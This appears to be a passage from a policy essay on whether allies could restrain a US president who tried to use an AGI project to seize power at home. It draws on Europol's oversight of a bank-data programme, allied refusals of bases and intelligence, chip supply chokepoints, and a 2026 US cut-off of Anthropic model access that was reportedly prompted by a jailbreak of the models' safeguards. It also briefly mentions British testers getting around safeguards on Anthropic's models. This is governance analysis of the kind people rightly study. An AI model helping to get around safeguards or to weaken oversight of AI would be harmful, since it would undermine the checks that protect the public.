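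Europol's own supervisory body was still uneasy in 2015, when it described a "massive, regular, data transfer" to the United States and saw a clear tension between this and narrowing the requests, according to Statewatch's *EU-USA Cooperation*. The Commission reported that the body also found that year that Europol was doing its job to the best of its abilities. On that view, the main fault was that the programme collected records in bulk, which a diligent checker could do little about from inside.

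Europol also benefits from the programme it checks. Almost half the leads from the programme's searches go to the EU, and between December 2018 and November 2021 Europol started 52 of the 508 European requests for searches. If Europol turned down an American request, European investigators might lose leads. The Commission stresses that cooperation on terrorism must stay separate from Europol's duty to check the requests, and says it has found no case in which one compromised the other. Allies that used an AGI project's models in their hospitals and armies would face the same conflict of interest and have much more to lose.

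The United States resisted outsiders' attempts to examine Europol's approvals. A member of the European Parliament objected to Europol keeping part of a 2012 inspection report secret and complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates bad administration in EU bodies. The United States refused to let the Ombudsman read the report. She closed her inquiry in September 2014 because she could not judge whether the contents justified the secrecy.

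The Treasury had earlier protested when the supervisory body decided to let members of a parliamentary committee see the same report. The Commission largely took the Treasury's side. It recommended asking the owner of such information for consent before sharing it, and coordinating future inspections to avoid "misleading public statements". The Commission was supposed to represent Europeans, but it restrained their own supervisory body, partly to protect a good working relationship with Washington.

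An AGI project could copy the best parts of the arrangement. Users of a powerful model would have to record a reason for each sensitive request, and overseers in the same building could block the request or hold back the answer. The Treasury's analysts made only 828 searches a month in the latest period, or about ten per working day for each of the four overseers. A government using AGI would make far more requests than people could read, so the overseers would need AI systems to pick out the suspicious ones. If the project supplied those systems, the overseers would again depend on the party they were checking.

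### When one pressure moves every ally

Even if some allies give in, a veto can survive as long as too few of them do so together. Suppose a president needs the consent of five of the eight allied founders, as he would under MacAskill's plan, and each ally has a 30 per cent chance of yielding. If they decide independently, the chance that exactly five yield is

56 × 0.3⁵ × 0.7³ ≈ 4.7 per cent,

where 56 is the number of ways to choose five allies from eight. Adding the chances for six, seven and eight brings the total to about 6 per cent. But if one common pressure moves all the allies together, they either all yield or all hold out, and the president succeeds 30 per cent of the time.

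| Chance that each ally yields | All decide independently | Common pressure half the time | Common pressure always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% | 5% | 10% |
| 30% | 6% | 18% | 30% |
| 50% | 36% | 43% | 50% |
| 70% | 81% | 75% | 70% |

Independence helps most when each ally is unlikely to yield. If each has a 10 per cent chance of yielding, the president's chance of success is more than 200 times higher under a common pressure than when the allies decide independently. Once each ally is more likely than not to yield, independence gives much less protection. Above about 60 per cent it helps the president, because at least five of the eight allies are likely to yield.

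Threats are more likely than payments to put pressure on all the allies at once, because a president can announce one threat to everybody. He could say that any government that votes no will lose American intelligence, military protection or access to AI. Four of the eight allies belong to the Five Eyes, so a threat to stop sharing intelligence could sway all four together, and he would then need only one more vote.

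The table suggests choosing founding countries that depend on the United States for different things. MacAskill's list only partly fits this. The four countries he adds for their role in the chip industry are outside the Five Eyes, but all four host American troops.

### Designs that protect independence

The evidence on how long overseers should serve is mixed. Two-year terms did not stop payments to Security Council members, since the aid started when a country took its seat and stopped when it left. For an individual inspector, a single long term removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment, but years inside an American project could give him an American outlook. A single, non-renewable term of about five years, followed by a ban on working for the companies he inspected, would be a sensible compromise, though nobody has tested it on AI inspectors. Allies should also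 get each successor's clearances before the previous inspector leaves, to avoid a gap like the one at the Treasury.

Both formal models support paying inspectors well, because a badly paid official is cheaper to bribe. Tirole's reasoning also supports rewarding them for what they uncover, but inspectors might then exaggerate, so any reward should depend on evidence others can check. Good pay protects against a company head who offers an inspector a job, but it doesn't help an honest inspector whose own government has made a deal with the president. That inspector would need the right to take the evidence elsewhere, for example to the legislatures of all the member countries.

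The bank-data programme provides the most useful evidence on appointments. The American government approved the European overseer and decided what he was cleared to see, which gave it power over the person checking it. But SWIFT also appointed overseers, and they kept working while the European waited for his clearances. An AGI project should likewise have several bodies appoint its overseers, and should not let the American side alone decide who gets clearance. Washington would probably resist that, and cases such as Klaus Fuchs's give it some justification. A possible compromise would let it object to an individual within a fixed time, but require it to show its evidence to the other founders.

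Overseers with their own technical staff are harder to mislead. Europol's officers understood terrorism investigations, so they could demand more detail in American requests, and Britain's AI testers themselves found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models. But expert overseers also need some independence from the agencies that benefit from what they oversee. Europol's officers judged the American requests while working for an agency that wanted the leads. An ally could reduce this conflict by placing its AI inspectors in a body with its own budget and computers, separate from the ministries that use the project's models.

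The founders should also publish how many decisions each ally's overseer questions and blocks. The Treasury already allows the Commission to publish the combined figures for its programme, so separate figures for each ally should reveal few secrets. Legislators could then ask why an overseer who used to object every month had stopped.

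## Withholding bases, overflight and intelligence

An overseer who stays independent still needs a government whose refusal has practical consequences. Allies have often refused to let American forces fly from their bases or through their airspace, and some have recently withheld intelligence. These cases are the best evidence of what happens when a friendly government says no to a president who intends to act anyway.

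### How often allies refuse

*Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh 2016), a RAND study, covers 1,126 formal American requests between 1945 and 2013 to use another country's territory or airspace for a particular operation. Governments granted 1,014, restricted 57 and denied 55. Refusals and restrictions often made an operation more complicated or dangerous but rarely prevented it.

Governments almost always agreed to help with disaster relief. They were most reluctant about limited punitive strikes, denying 11 of 33 requests, so that these strikes made up 3 per cent of all requests but a fifth of the denials. They denied 8 per cent of requests for major combat operations. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh attribute the difference to fear of retaliation, because a limited strike weakens the enemy less than a full-scale war does and leaves it able to hit back at any neighbour that helped.

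The closest allies refused least often. Some countries host American forces because their leaders broadly agree with Washington about security, and these "enduring partners" granted unrestricted access 97 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for countries that host the forces mainly for money or aid. Britain, Germany, Japan and Australia are all enduring partners and are all on MacAskill's list of founding members. However, the study dates most of these partnerships from around the end of the Cold War, and governments in general refused less often after it ended, so the period may partly explain the high figure.

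The data also leave out requests that Washington never made. In 1964 the State Department stopped the air force from asking to use an American base in Libya for a hostage rescue in the Congo, because it was negotiating to keep the base. In June 2025 Washington told Britain that it was going to bomb Iran but did not ask to use Diego Garcia, the joint base in the Indian Ocean, according to The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*. If officials ever abandoned an operation because they expected every ally to refuse, it would not appear in the data. The finding that refusals rarely prevented an operation therefore covers only operations for which Washington made a formal request.

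### What refusal cost in six cases

| Operation | What allies withheld | What it cost the United States | How the operation went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airlift of arms to Israel, 1973 | Bases in every European ally except Portugal | Dependence on one airfield in the Azores | Through that airfield |
| Rescue of the ship *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Thai air bases | The loss of its bases in Thailand a year later | From the Thai bases, against the prime minister's orders |
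| Air raid on Libya, 1986 | French and Spanish airspace | A 13-hour mission with up to 12 refuellings per aircraft | From Britain, around Spain and Portugal |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Turkish territory for ground troops | A planned attack from the north | From the south |
| Strikes on suspected drug boats, 2025 | Intelligence from Britain and others | Not publicly known | With American intelligence |
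| War on Iran, 2026 | Spanish bases and airspace, and British bases at first | The removal of 15 aircraft from Spain | Without Spain, and with limited British help from March |

In 1973 Western Europe bought about 80 per cent of its oil from the Middle East, and its governments feared an Arab embargo. Several declared themselves neutral before Washington asked them for anything. West Germany ignored American arms shipments from its territory, then demanded an end to them after the press learned that Israeli ships were loading American weapons at Bremerhaven. Portugal, which could get oil from its colony Angola, opened its base in the Azores under heavy American pressure.

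One willing host was enough, so refusing access is weaker than refusing consent on a board. Four allies could block a major decision under MacAskill's plan, but every country on a usable route would have to refuse to deny American aircraft a base. If there were four such countries and each independently had a 70 per cent chance of refusing, all four would refuse only 24 per cent of the time.

The raid on Libya followed a bombing in Berlin that killed two American servicemen. France feared that helping would lead to more violence and worried about French hostages in Lebanon. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, let American bombers fly from Britain on condition that the attack was proportionate and hit only sites directly connected with terrorism. Her conditions gave Britain a claim to influence the choice of targets, while the French and Spanish refusals affected only the route.

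Turkey's refusal in 2003 disrupted American plans more seriously. The Bush administration wanted an infantry division to attack Iraq from Turkish soil and reportedly offered a $6 billion aid package in return. Turkey's constitution requires parliament to approve the stationing of foreign troops. On 1 March, 264 members voted in favour and 250 against, but 19 abstentions left the motion short of the majority it needed. The government was willing to make the deal, so it would probably have gone ahead without the parliamentary vote. An AGI agreement could use the same protection by requiring an ally's legislature to approve any loosening of the rules on whom the models obey.

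### When the United States ignored a refusal

A host government's refusal may not stop forces already on its soil. In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship. Thailand's prime minister forbade the United States to use Thai air bases for a rescue and demanded that newly arrived marines leave at once. Thai generals privately signalled their approval, much as Canadian officers had acted without waiting for their prime minister's approval in 1962. The Americans launched the operation and recovered the ship and crew, though many servicemen died. Public anger in Thailand made negotiations over the bases harder, and the last American troops left in the summer of 1976.

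Losing the bases hurt the United States, but it happened a year too late to affect the rescue. A president who expected to be beyond challenge once he had seized power would have even less reason to worry about what allies might do a year later.

Austria had more success in 1958, when American aircraft crossed its airspace without permission on their way to Lebanon. According to Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, Washington largely ignored Austria's protests until the Austrians threatened to shoot the aircraft down. The Americans then took a longer route, though probably not only because of the threat, since they also feared that the Soviet Union would exploit the bad publicity. Still, the case supports MacAskill's view that allies need some physical means of enforcing their rights.

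### The British right to a joint decision

Britain lost its veto over the atomic bomb in 1948 but soon acquired a more limited right because it hosted American bombers. After the Korean War began in 1950, the US Air Force started delivering parts for atomic bombs to British bases, and the British government asked for a promise that no nuclear strike would be launched from those bases without its consent. The National Security Archive writes that the Truman administration could not refuse. A communiqué drafted in January 1952 made the use of the bases in an emergency "a matter for joint decision" by the two governments, in light of the circumstances at the time. The reference to circumstances was an escape clause, because a sudden attack might leave the United States no time to consult Britain.

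President Eisenhower reaffirmed this commitment in 1953, though not Truman's wider promise. In 1958 the two governments agreed on a procedure under which the president and prime minister would confer by telephone if circumstances allowed. If radar showed an imminent attack, commanders could send their bombers as far as a fixed line, which the crews could not cross without further orders.

The United States still refused to accept a veto over its nuclear forces in Britain, except for a group of Thor missiles that it agreed to place there that year. These were under a two-key arrangement intended to prevent either government from launching them alone, so Britain's part in a launch decision did not depend on the American president consulting it first.

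British prime ministers routinely asked presidents to reaffirm the understanding when either country changed leaders. As far as anyone knows, presidents agreed to every revision the British proposed. The arrangement has lasted far longer than the 1943 veto, probably because the United States still wants the bases and Britain still controls the land they stand on. It also restricts Washington less, since the United States can use the same weapons from elsewhere without asking Britain.

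### Britain and the war on Iran

In February 2026, when President Trump was preparing to attack Iran, Britain refused to let American bombers fly from Diego Garcia or from RAF Fairford, an air base in England. The Washington Times (2026), citing The Times of London, reported that long-standing agreements allow the United States to use the bases only for operations agreed in advance. The Free Press Journal attributed the refusal to a reported warning from government lawyers that taking part could breach international law.

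Trump then attacked a British plan to hand the Chagos Islands, which include Diego Garcia, to Mauritius. He had previously supported the plan. Padgett, in *UK refuses to let Trump use RAF bases to strike Iran*, presents the attack as Trump's response to the refusal, but The War Zone, also relying on The Times, describes the quarrel over the islands as the reason for the refusal. If The War Zone is right, the refusal was partly a bargaining move and is weaker evidence of Britain's view of the law.

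The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February without using British bases. On 1 March the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, changed his position. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) explains that Britain now allowed flights from the bases if the aircraft acted only to defend Britain's allies in the region. It argues that the distinction between defence and offence would probably be impossible to maintain during a war. A bomber that destroys an Iranian missile launcher may protect a Gulf state, but it also helps the American offensive.

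Turkey and Spain had behaved similarly in the 1991 Gulf War, relaxing their limits on American forces once the fighting began. After a war has started, an ally can no longer prevent it by refusing to help, and may hope to gain some influence by helping. Allies might be tempted to reason the same way about a president who had already taken control of an AGI project.

### Spain and the threat to its trade

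Spain became stricter as the war went on. It refused to let the United States use Rota and Morón, two jointly operated bases, for attacks that the United Nations Charter did not cover. The United States moved 15 aircraft out of Spain, according to TRT World (2026). Flight-tracking maps cited by Newser showed that most were refuelling tankers bound for Germany and elsewhere.

On 3 March Trump threatened to cut off all trade with Spain. He also claimed that the United States could use the bases without permission, saying "We could just fly in and use it" (OPB, *Trump threatens to cut off trade with Spain*, 2026). The White House then announced that Spain had agreed to cooperate, but the Spanish government denied this. In a televised address quoted by PBS, Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez said that Spain would not be complicit in something harmful "just out of fear of reprisals from someone".

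By 30 March Spain had also closed its airspace to flights connected with the war. The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, complained that an alliance in which the United States defended Europe but could not use European bases was "not a very good arrangement". He said the relationship would have to be re-examined (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

The European Union helped Spain resist. Its members share a single trade policy, and the European Commission declared its full solidarity with Spain and its readiness to protect the bloc's interests (Fortune, 2026). Punishing Spain therefore risked a dispute with all 27 members. Allies in an AGI project could similarly agree in advance to respond together if Washington threatened one of them over its vote, which would make it harder for a president to win over governments one at a time.

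### Intelligence on the drug boats

In autumn 2025, American forces were attacking boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific that the administration accused of smuggling drugs. Britain had long helped the United States find smugglers, partly with intelligence from its Caribbean territories. *UK suspends some intelligence sharing with US over boat strike concerns* (Bertrand, 2025) reported that Britain had stopped passing on information about suspected drug boats because it thought the strikes were illegal and did not want to be complicit.

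Canada kept working with the US Coast Guard but told Washington that it did not want its intelligence used to target boats for deadly strikes, according to Just Security's *Early Edition* (2025). Colombia's president ordered his security forces to suspend communications with American agencies for as long as the strikes continued.

The attacks continued. When the British decision became public on 11 November, the United States had acknowledged 19 strikes and 76 deaths, according to The Week's *UK, Colombia halt intel to US over boat attacks*. Two days later the administration announced the campaign under the name Operation Southern Spear. Just Security's *The International Law Obligation of States to Stop Intelligence Support* later put the death toll at 83.

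Without British help, American forces may have missed some boats, but outsiders cannot check. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced two more strikes the day before the news broke and said "our intelligence" had linked both boats to smuggling. The Daily Beast's *Key Trump Ally Stops Sending Intel Over ‘Illegal’ Boat Strikes* notes that the administration had published no evidence for such claims.

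### Why these tools do little against a seizure of power at home

All of these refusals concerned the use of force outside the United States. Allies have influence over such operations because American aircraft need somewhere to land and refuel on the way to distant countries such as Libya or Iran. A president who used AGI against his opponents at home, for example to arrest a state governor, could rely on American bases, airspace and police records, so closing European airfields would not stop him.

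Intelligence is a partial exception. Allied agencies may know things about Americans who travel, bank or communicate abroad, and they could refuse to share it with a president who might use it against his critics. In October 2025 the heads of the Dutch civilian and military intelligence agencies said publicly that they had cut back what they shared with the United States, including on Russia. One said his service had to be alert to "the politicization of our intelligence and the violation of human rights". The Dutch objection was broader than Britain's, since it concerned how the American government might use intelligence in general. But a president with AGI would have so much information from American sources that losing allied intelligence might make little difference to him.

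Allies could also make it harder for a president to fight a foreign war that he was using to justify emergency powers at home. Their refusal would help only if it prevented or shortened the war, and none of the six cases gives much reason to expect that.

### Whether refusal influences Americans

A refusal that does not stop an operation may still affect how Americans judge it. An officer who has heard only from the administration's lawyers might doubt an order after learning that British lawyers consider it illegal. Members of Congress might demand an explanation, and voters might take the objection more seriously because it comes from an ally.

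There is some evidence that the message reaches Congress. On 20 November 2025, nine days after the news about British intelligence, two House Democrats cited the British, Colombian and Dutch decisions in a letter to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence (Himes and Castro, 2025). The allies had given them facts to use in questioning the administration. But their party was in the minority, so they could not force Gabbard to answer, and they may well have opposed the strikes already.

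The evidence about officers and voters is weaker. There is no public record of an American officer refusing to take part in the boat strikes or the Iran war because an ally considered them illegal, though allied objections may have raised private doubts that left no trace. An allied refusal can also backfire with voters. Rubio accused Spain's leaders of "bragging" about closing their airspace, and a president can easily present foreign criticism as disloyalty by countries that Americans pay to defend.

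Refusals by several governments over a long period have had more effect on policy. During the 1990s, Arab publics increasingly blamed American sanctions and bombing for the suffering of Iraqis, and Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states became less willing to let the United States attack Iraq from their territory. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh write that the Clinton administration responded by avoiding further large bombing campaigns and choosing smaller attacks that drew less attention and did not require its partners to make controversial decisions. The pressure worked on an administration that wanted to keep its partners, but the next president invaded Iraq even though Saudi Arabia and Turkey restricted what American forces could do from their territory.

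Americans also have good reason to ask why an ally is refusing. In the cases that Pettyjohn and Kavanagh studied, governments often refused because they feared retaliation or their own voters. A European government that refused to support the 1973 airlift because it feared for its oil supply was not judging whether the airlift was legal. A refusal is better evidence of illegality if the ally usually agrees, explains its legal reasons in public and has something to lose by refusing.

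Britain's decision on the drug boats met only part of that standard. Britain rarely refuses the United States, and it risked annoying its most important ally, but it did not announce the decision. The pause in intelligence sharing had begun earlier in the autumn, according to the UK Defence Journal, so for some time Americans could not have known about it. Daily Sabah's *UK halts sharing some intel with US over deadly Caribbean strikes* reported that the prime minister's office did not deny the story when CNN broke it. Spain explained its legal objection openly and accepted the risk of losing trade. But its prime minister was also campaigning on the slogan "No to the war", which made the objection easier for Americans to dismiss as politics.

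A more recent RAND study gives some reason to take refusals seriously. It concludes that peacetime American policy can do little to change whether allies grant access in a war, because their decisions depend more on the particular conflict and their broader political alignment. If so, Washington cannot easily secure an ally's approval years ahead.

Britain withheld its intelligence to avoid complicity in the strikes, which is a different aim from stopping them. Human Rights Watch (2025) likewise urged governments working with the United States against drug smuggling to avoid complicity in the killings. A government can do that by withdrawing, whatever the United States does next. But if an ally in an AGI project withdrew its inspectors in protest, it would stop helping the president and also lose sight of what he was doing, just when Congress and the courts most needed an outside witness.

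## Chips, markets and access to AI models as leverage

A president who turns AGI on his opponents at home needs computers, even if he doesn't need Spanish airfields. American AI developers depend on allied companies for several parts of those computers, so allied governments could try to restrain him by stopping the sale of those parts.

### What American AI needs from its allies

Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon with light. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which ORF Middle East, a research institute, describes as the only practical way to mass-produce chips for current AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines. It produces about 70 a year, according to Dylan in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. Its only competitor in the previous generation of machines is Nikon of Japan. Canon has spent years on a method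 that stamps patterns onto silicon, but nobody has made stamps that last.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machines steer it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. Another German company, Trumpf, builds the laser that creates the light by heating droplets of tin. Either the Dutch or the German government could therefore stop production on its own. If each had a 20 per cent chance of acting, and they decided independently, there would be a 36 per cent chance that at least one of them acted. Military bases are different, because one willing host can make up for everyone else's refusal.

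| Item | Main source | Share of world supply | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | All | None in mass production |
| Mirrors for these machines | Zeiss, Germany | All | None |
| Three specialised chemicals for chips and screens | Japan | 70 to 90 per cent in 2019 | Other suppliers, given time |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, South Korea | Most | Micron of the United States, in part |
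| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC, Taiwan | Most | Smaller output in the United States and South Korea |

The Japanese figure comes from Modern Diplomacy's *The Tech Cold War* (2026) and may have changed since. One of the three chemicals is photoresist, a coating that hardens or softens where light strikes it. High-bandwidth memory sits beside an AI chip and feeds it the model's weights. WITA, a trade association in Washington, calls South Korean memory and Dutch machines "genuine chokepoints" without which the global AI industry could not function.

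Taiwan could do the most damage by refusing to sell, because it makes the finished chips. The Dutch institute Clingendael cites American and European efforts to attract TSMC's factories as evidence that they are hard to recreate elsewhere. But Taiwan relies on American help against China, and MacAskill's plan does not include Taiwan among the founding members.

Taiwan's role also complicates a Dutch embargo. American companies design most AI chips but have them made largely in Taiwan, with South Korean memory. To slow American AI, the Dutch would have to stop selling chipmaking machines to factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which would hurt two friendly economies before it hurt the president.

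### How long a supply cut takes to hurt

An allied embargo would slow the growth of American computing power, but chips already installed would keep running. Suppose an AGI project has 1 million chips and receives 50,000 more each month. New lithography machines would raise that to 70,000 a month in the second year and 90,000 in the third. If allies stop selling the machines, existing factories continue to supply 50,000 chips a month. If allies stop selling memory, chip deliveries end once suppliers have used up their memory stocks, say after three months. The table compares the number of chips the project would have with and without each embargo.

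| What allies withhold | Shortfall after two weeks | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | None | None | 20% |
| Memory | None | 28% | 67% |

These inputs are invented, and the second row leaves out American memory chips, which would reduce the shortfall. ASML could act faster by withdrawing the engineers who work alongside its machines, since some repairs require skills learned only on the job. Even then, chip factories would fail before data centres did.

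None of these measures would take effect in time to stop a seizure of power that took days or weeks. An embargo would have time to work if a president instead replaced officials and soldiers with AI over several years. This would require a lot of computing power, but not all the chips in the country. If he needed a tenth of the 3.5 million chips planned for the third year, or 350,000, the 1.15 million left under a memory embargo would be more than three times that number.

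Rival AI companies, universities and state governments are best placed to resist the president, and an embargo would leave them short of chips too. The president could then ration the remaining chips, as governments often do in an emergency, and send most of them to his own project. He would have fewer chips than he had planned, but perhaps a larger share of the national total.

Japan's 2019 restrictions show that a government can hold out against export controls for years. In a dispute over compensation for its colonial rule of Korea, Japan tightened exports to South Korea of the three chemicals in the table, which South Korean companies needed to make screens and memory chips. The companies found other sources for part of their supply and kept their factories running. Japan lifted the restrictions only in 2023, after a new South Korean president had offered a settlement. An embargo meant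 to protect American democracy might likewise last until the next presidential election, so it would be of little use if the danger is that the president will not allow a fair election.

### American parts in Dutch machines

ASML also depends on the United States. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, and ASML makes its machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy. The US government could therefore stop EUV production too.

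American export law normally covers a product made abroad only if American components account for more than a set share of its value, known as the *de minimis* threshold. The Commerce Department can lower that threshold to zero, so that a single American part is enough. Under the foreign direct product rule, it can also control goods made abroad with American technology or software, which include almost all advanced chips and the machines that make them.

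Dylan, who formerly led policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, interviewed former American and Dutch officials about how Washington used these powers. In October 2022 the United States restricted American companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China and asked allies to follow. The Dutch agreed in January 2023 to limit exports of ASML's older machines, and published rules in June. In October 2023 Washington set a zero threshold for American content in some machines that the Dutch rules didn't cover. The Dutch added those machines to their rules in September 2024, and in December the United States also applied the foreign direct product rule.

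The evidence that some of this reflects Dutch influence is mixed. American officials described the 2022 restrictions on their own companies as a "down payment" on a deal with allies, and Washington accepted a delay of months before the Dutch limits took effect. ASML used the delay to raise China's share of its sales from 14 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in 2023. But Dylan concludes that the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and finds that several American officials regretted not moving faster.

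None of the former American officials said they held back the stronger rule because they feared Dutch retaliation. They waited mainly because President Biden wanted to work with allies rather than coerce them. Such restraint depends on the president's preferences, and a president who cared less about alliances could have used the stronger rule from the start. The case is limited evidence because the dispute was about sales to China and the Dutch never threatened to cut off America. The officials may also remember themselves as more generous and less worried than they were.

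A commentary from Bond University in Australia argues that the Netherlands, not Washington, holds the most important lever in the contest with China. The Dutch have given up billions of dollars in Chinese sales on the assumption that America is a reliable partner, and they could resume those sales. This threat is more believable than an embargo on the United States, because the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML would profit from carrying it out. But the sales would strengthen China, and a president could use that as a reason to demand more power at home.

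### The June 2026 cut-off

Washington can also withhold access to AI models. In early June 2026, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, but they lost it less than two weeks later. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order did not exempt citizens of allied countries. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers that day.

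The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique had found only a few minor software flaws, which other companies' models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger. It also said that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

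The government did not publish the order, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely legal basis. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for any activity that might help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had regularly sent such "is informed" letters about sales of chips and equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one against every foreigner in the world. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that exports of the models no longer needed a licence, which supports this reading.

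The US government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). These were American organisations, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*, so allied governments still had to wait. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on future releases.

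On 26 June, OpenAI also announced that, at the government's request, it would first release GPT‑5.6 Sol to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government who they were (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving customers one by one. Earlier that month, Trump had signed an executive order that set up only a voluntary review of new models. Washington later lifted this restriction on OpenAI too and, as far as the public record shows, never issued the company a formal order.

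European officials protested within days. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. On 15 June his superior, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and asked for cooperation on powerful models, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). Both concluded that Europe needed to depend less on foreign technology, but neither threatened to withhold ASML's machines or close the European market.

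Private pressure from allies may have contributed to the reversal. The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, were due to dine with the heads of AI companies on 17 June. But the terms Lutnick described concerned only Anthropic and the American government, so the company's promises are a simpler explanation.

The Commission had complained that Europeans were losing access, and Washington could have satisfied it by exempting them. The commerce secretary could still have decided by unpublished letter which Americans could use a model. Europeans had good reason to defend their own users first, but an ally that wanted to restrain a president would have had to object to access decisions made by unpublished letter even after regaining its own access.

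### Europe's power over companies

Allies are also customers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order a company to reduce serious risks. If that fails, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion.

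These powers could restrain a company head who was hiding something in a product. If the Commission suspected a secret loyalty, it could ask for access to the model and its source code, and fine the company for refusing. The company head would have to lie to a regulator he does not control, or give up a large market and explain why to his shareholders. But the Act does not cover research and development before a model goes on sale, so it may not apply to a model that the company keeps for its own use.

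The EU's AI Act gives a president much less to fear than it gives companies. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Neither the Act nor a British testing law would cover US government models that nobody offered for sale in the EU or Britain. If a president ordered a private company to build obedient models, the EU could fine the company for what it sold in Europe. The company would then have to choose between losing European customers and defying the US government, which can prosecute its staff.

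Washington can retaliate against European fines as well. The EU fined Google nearly €3 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, and Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day. Under a 2023 law, the EU can respond to economic coercion with tariffs or limits on American services. But the Commission normally has up to four months to examine a case, and member governments then have up to ten weeks to decide whether coercion has taken place. The law also covers only pressure on the EU or its members, so it could help a member that Washington was punishing for its vote on an AGI board, but it gives the EU no grounds to act when a president mistreats Americans.

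### Securing access or restraining a president

Most writers on allied leverage ask how countries outside the United States and China can keep using the best AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes four futures that differ in how fast AI improves and how far the best systems stay ahead of cheaper ones. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington has both the means and a motive to keep the best models for itself. Some countries might then do best to hold a part of the supply chain that makes Washington reluctant to cut them off. The paper finds such leverage useful in almost every future. Of the four, the future with fast progress and a large gap is also most like one in which a single American AGI project could dominate.

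Brookings and the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) put more weight on middle powers acting together. In September 2026, Brookings argued that no middle power could match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that a group of them could keep real choices and some bargaining power. ECFR's *Capability club*, published in February 2026, proposes that the EU and countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea share research and computing. The EU plans to spend €20 billion on facilities that can each hold up to 100,000 advanced chips, and would open them to partners who paid a share and offered access to their own facilities. The club would start far behind the United States and China, which have about 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity.

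European researchers quoted by The Decoder were similarly split after the June order. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to build and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats.

According to Dylan, a country has real leverage only if it controls something the stronger power cannot easily replace, would lose less from a cut-off than the stronger power, and can survive retaliation. The Netherlands meets the first condition through ASML, but alone it probably fails the other two. Acting with other allies would help most with retaliation, as the EU's support for Spain did in March 2026. Washington has reason to prevent such joint action. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* observes that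 the United States prefers to deal with the Netherlands separately, and that Europe's lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining position.

Under these conditions, allies might secure access to American models fairly often, because Washington gives up little by granting it and American companies earn money from it. It is harder for them to restrain a president at home, because a chip shortage would first hurt companies and their customers. Those companies might turn against him. Their opposition could matter a great deal early in a slow seizure of power, while he still needed their engineers and donations, but it would matter much less once his AI systems could do the engineers' work.

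Even allies with enough leverage might not use it this way. ECFR notes that most middle powers take little interest in joint AI governance and care more about innovation. Guaranteed access would also give an ally one more thing to lose by speaking up.

Allies could reduce this problem by linking the two aims in advance. A supply contract might let ASML or a South Korean memory company suspend deliveries if the American project stopped sending usage logs to its overseers. A suspension would take effect slowly, but the erosion of rights it is meant to prevent is also slow, and American managers would know in advance what would happen if they shut the overseers out. Washington would agree to such a clause only if it badly wanted the hardware and expected to keep its promises.

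At present, the United States sets the conditions for cooperation. It leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that work together on AI supply chains, whose early members included Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. According to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*, the State Department has said that no country can be a trusted partner in the group while taking a substantial part in initiatives that promote "a competing vision for super intelligence". The department was responding to a rival organisation led by China, but it could say the same about allies that made their chip sales depend on how a US president governed.

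## Allied oversight compared with American checks

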